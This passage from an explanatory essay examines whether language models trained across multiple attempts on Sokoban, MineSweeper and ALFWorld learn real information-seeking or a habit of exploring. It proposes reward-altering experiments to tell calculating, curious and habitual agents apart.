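Sokoban is a useful check on this interpretation because the whole board is visible, so the model has no hidden facts to discover. Training across attempts still raised its success rate within three attempts by almost 12 percentage points. Some of the benefit must therefore come from trying a different plan after a failure. Jiang and colleagues also found that this training preserved more variety in the model's attempts than ordinary training did. Variety helps exploration, but it doesn't show that the model chose actions for the information they would provide.

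The model trained across attempts kept its lead on harder boards, which had new layouts with more boxes or more mines but the same rewards as in training. It led by about 10 percentage points on the hardest Sokoban boards and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards.

A test in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, comes closer to changing the reward. Jiang and colleagues trained models to pick up, examine, clean and heat objects, then asked them to cool objects or move two at once. Models trained across attempts succeeded 81.0% of the time on cooling and 50.2% on moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for models given ordinary training. The goals were new and the household was mostly familiar, although cooling also requires an action that the practice tasks didn't.

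The lead on cooling is 23 percentage points, about the same as on cleaning, which the models had practised. What they learned from multiple attempts therefore carried over to a new goal. But all these chores require finding the right object, so a habit of searching the house would help with cooling as much as with cleaning.

These language models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The experiments are much better evidence of what different kinds of training change than of how well today's leading systems explore.

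### Changing only the reward

The tests on new games and chores do not show why a network looks for information, because information was still useful in all of them. A network might look because it computes that the information will help, because it assigns value to information in general, or because looking usually led to reward in training. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can keep the environment fixed and change the reward so that the usual information becomes worthless or getting it loses more reward than it brings.

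Suppose a network trains in thousands of versions of the closed room, where the owner always wants the box and reading a notice always reduces the return by 0.05. Reading the label yields 0.95 and guessing yields 0.5, so the network learns to read it. At test, the owner asks for the blue key itself, whichever lock it fits. The network gets 1 if it brings the key without reading anything, and 0.95 if it reads the label first.

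A calculating agent would skip the label. A network that still reads it may have either a drive for information or a habit of reading labels, and the experimenter needs further conditions to tell which. In the table, each agent can read only one notice. The curious agent also wants reward, but would give up 0.2 of reward for one bit of any information.

| Condition at test | Calculating agent | Curious agent | Habitual agent |
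|---|---|---|---|
| The owner wants the box | Reads the label | Reads the label | Reads the label |
| The owner wants the blue key | Reads nothing | Reads a notice | Reads the label |
| The owner wants the box, but reading now takes off 0.6 | Reads nothing | Reads the label | Reads the label |
| The owner wants heat | Reads the plate | Reads the plate | Reads the label |
| The owner wants the blue key, and the only thing to read is a card with a random bit | Reads nothing | Reads the card | Reads nothing |

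The request for heat reveals a habit, because a habitual agent reads the wrong notice. The card with the random bit reveals a general drive, because the card is useless and reading it has never led to reward. When the penalty for reading is 0.6, the label still raises the chance of success by 0.5, but that gain no longer makes up for the penalty. The other conditions need a small penalty too, because without one a calculating agent would have no reason to avoid useless information.

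The network must have registered that the reward has changed, because reading the label is sensible if it still treats the box as something the owner may want. The experimenter should therefore check that the network brings the blue key when the room has no notices. A network that fails this check hasn't interpreted the request correctly, and its behaviour with the label present is hard to interpret. The experimenter should also count how often the network reads each notice, since a score alone can fail to reveal unnecessary reading, as in the bandit that changes after every round.

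A network might pass the test because its practice rooms already included requests for keys. To find out whether practising more kinds of request leads to general exploration, an experimenter could train separate networks on one, ten and a hundred kinds, then test them all on kinds that none had practised. If it does, the networks with more varied practice should be better at reading only the notices relevant to the new request. If they keep reading irrelevant notices, they have learned a broader reading habit instead of general exploration.

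If the network is a language model, the experimenter should run the same test before and after training it to explore. The original model may already understand from ordinary text that it doesn't need a label to bring a blue key. Training on games where asking questions nearly always helps could then make it worse at recognising when it has nothing to find out.

The existing tasks would need only small changes. In ALFWorld, the request could state exactly where the object is, and the experimenter could count how many cupboards the model still opens. In MineSweeper, the instructions could say that only the first attempt counts. A model that had learned to weigh the benefit of exploring against its drawbacks would then play more like the ordinary model, which solves 52% of boards on its first attempt, while a model with a fixed habit of exploring would stay near 44%.
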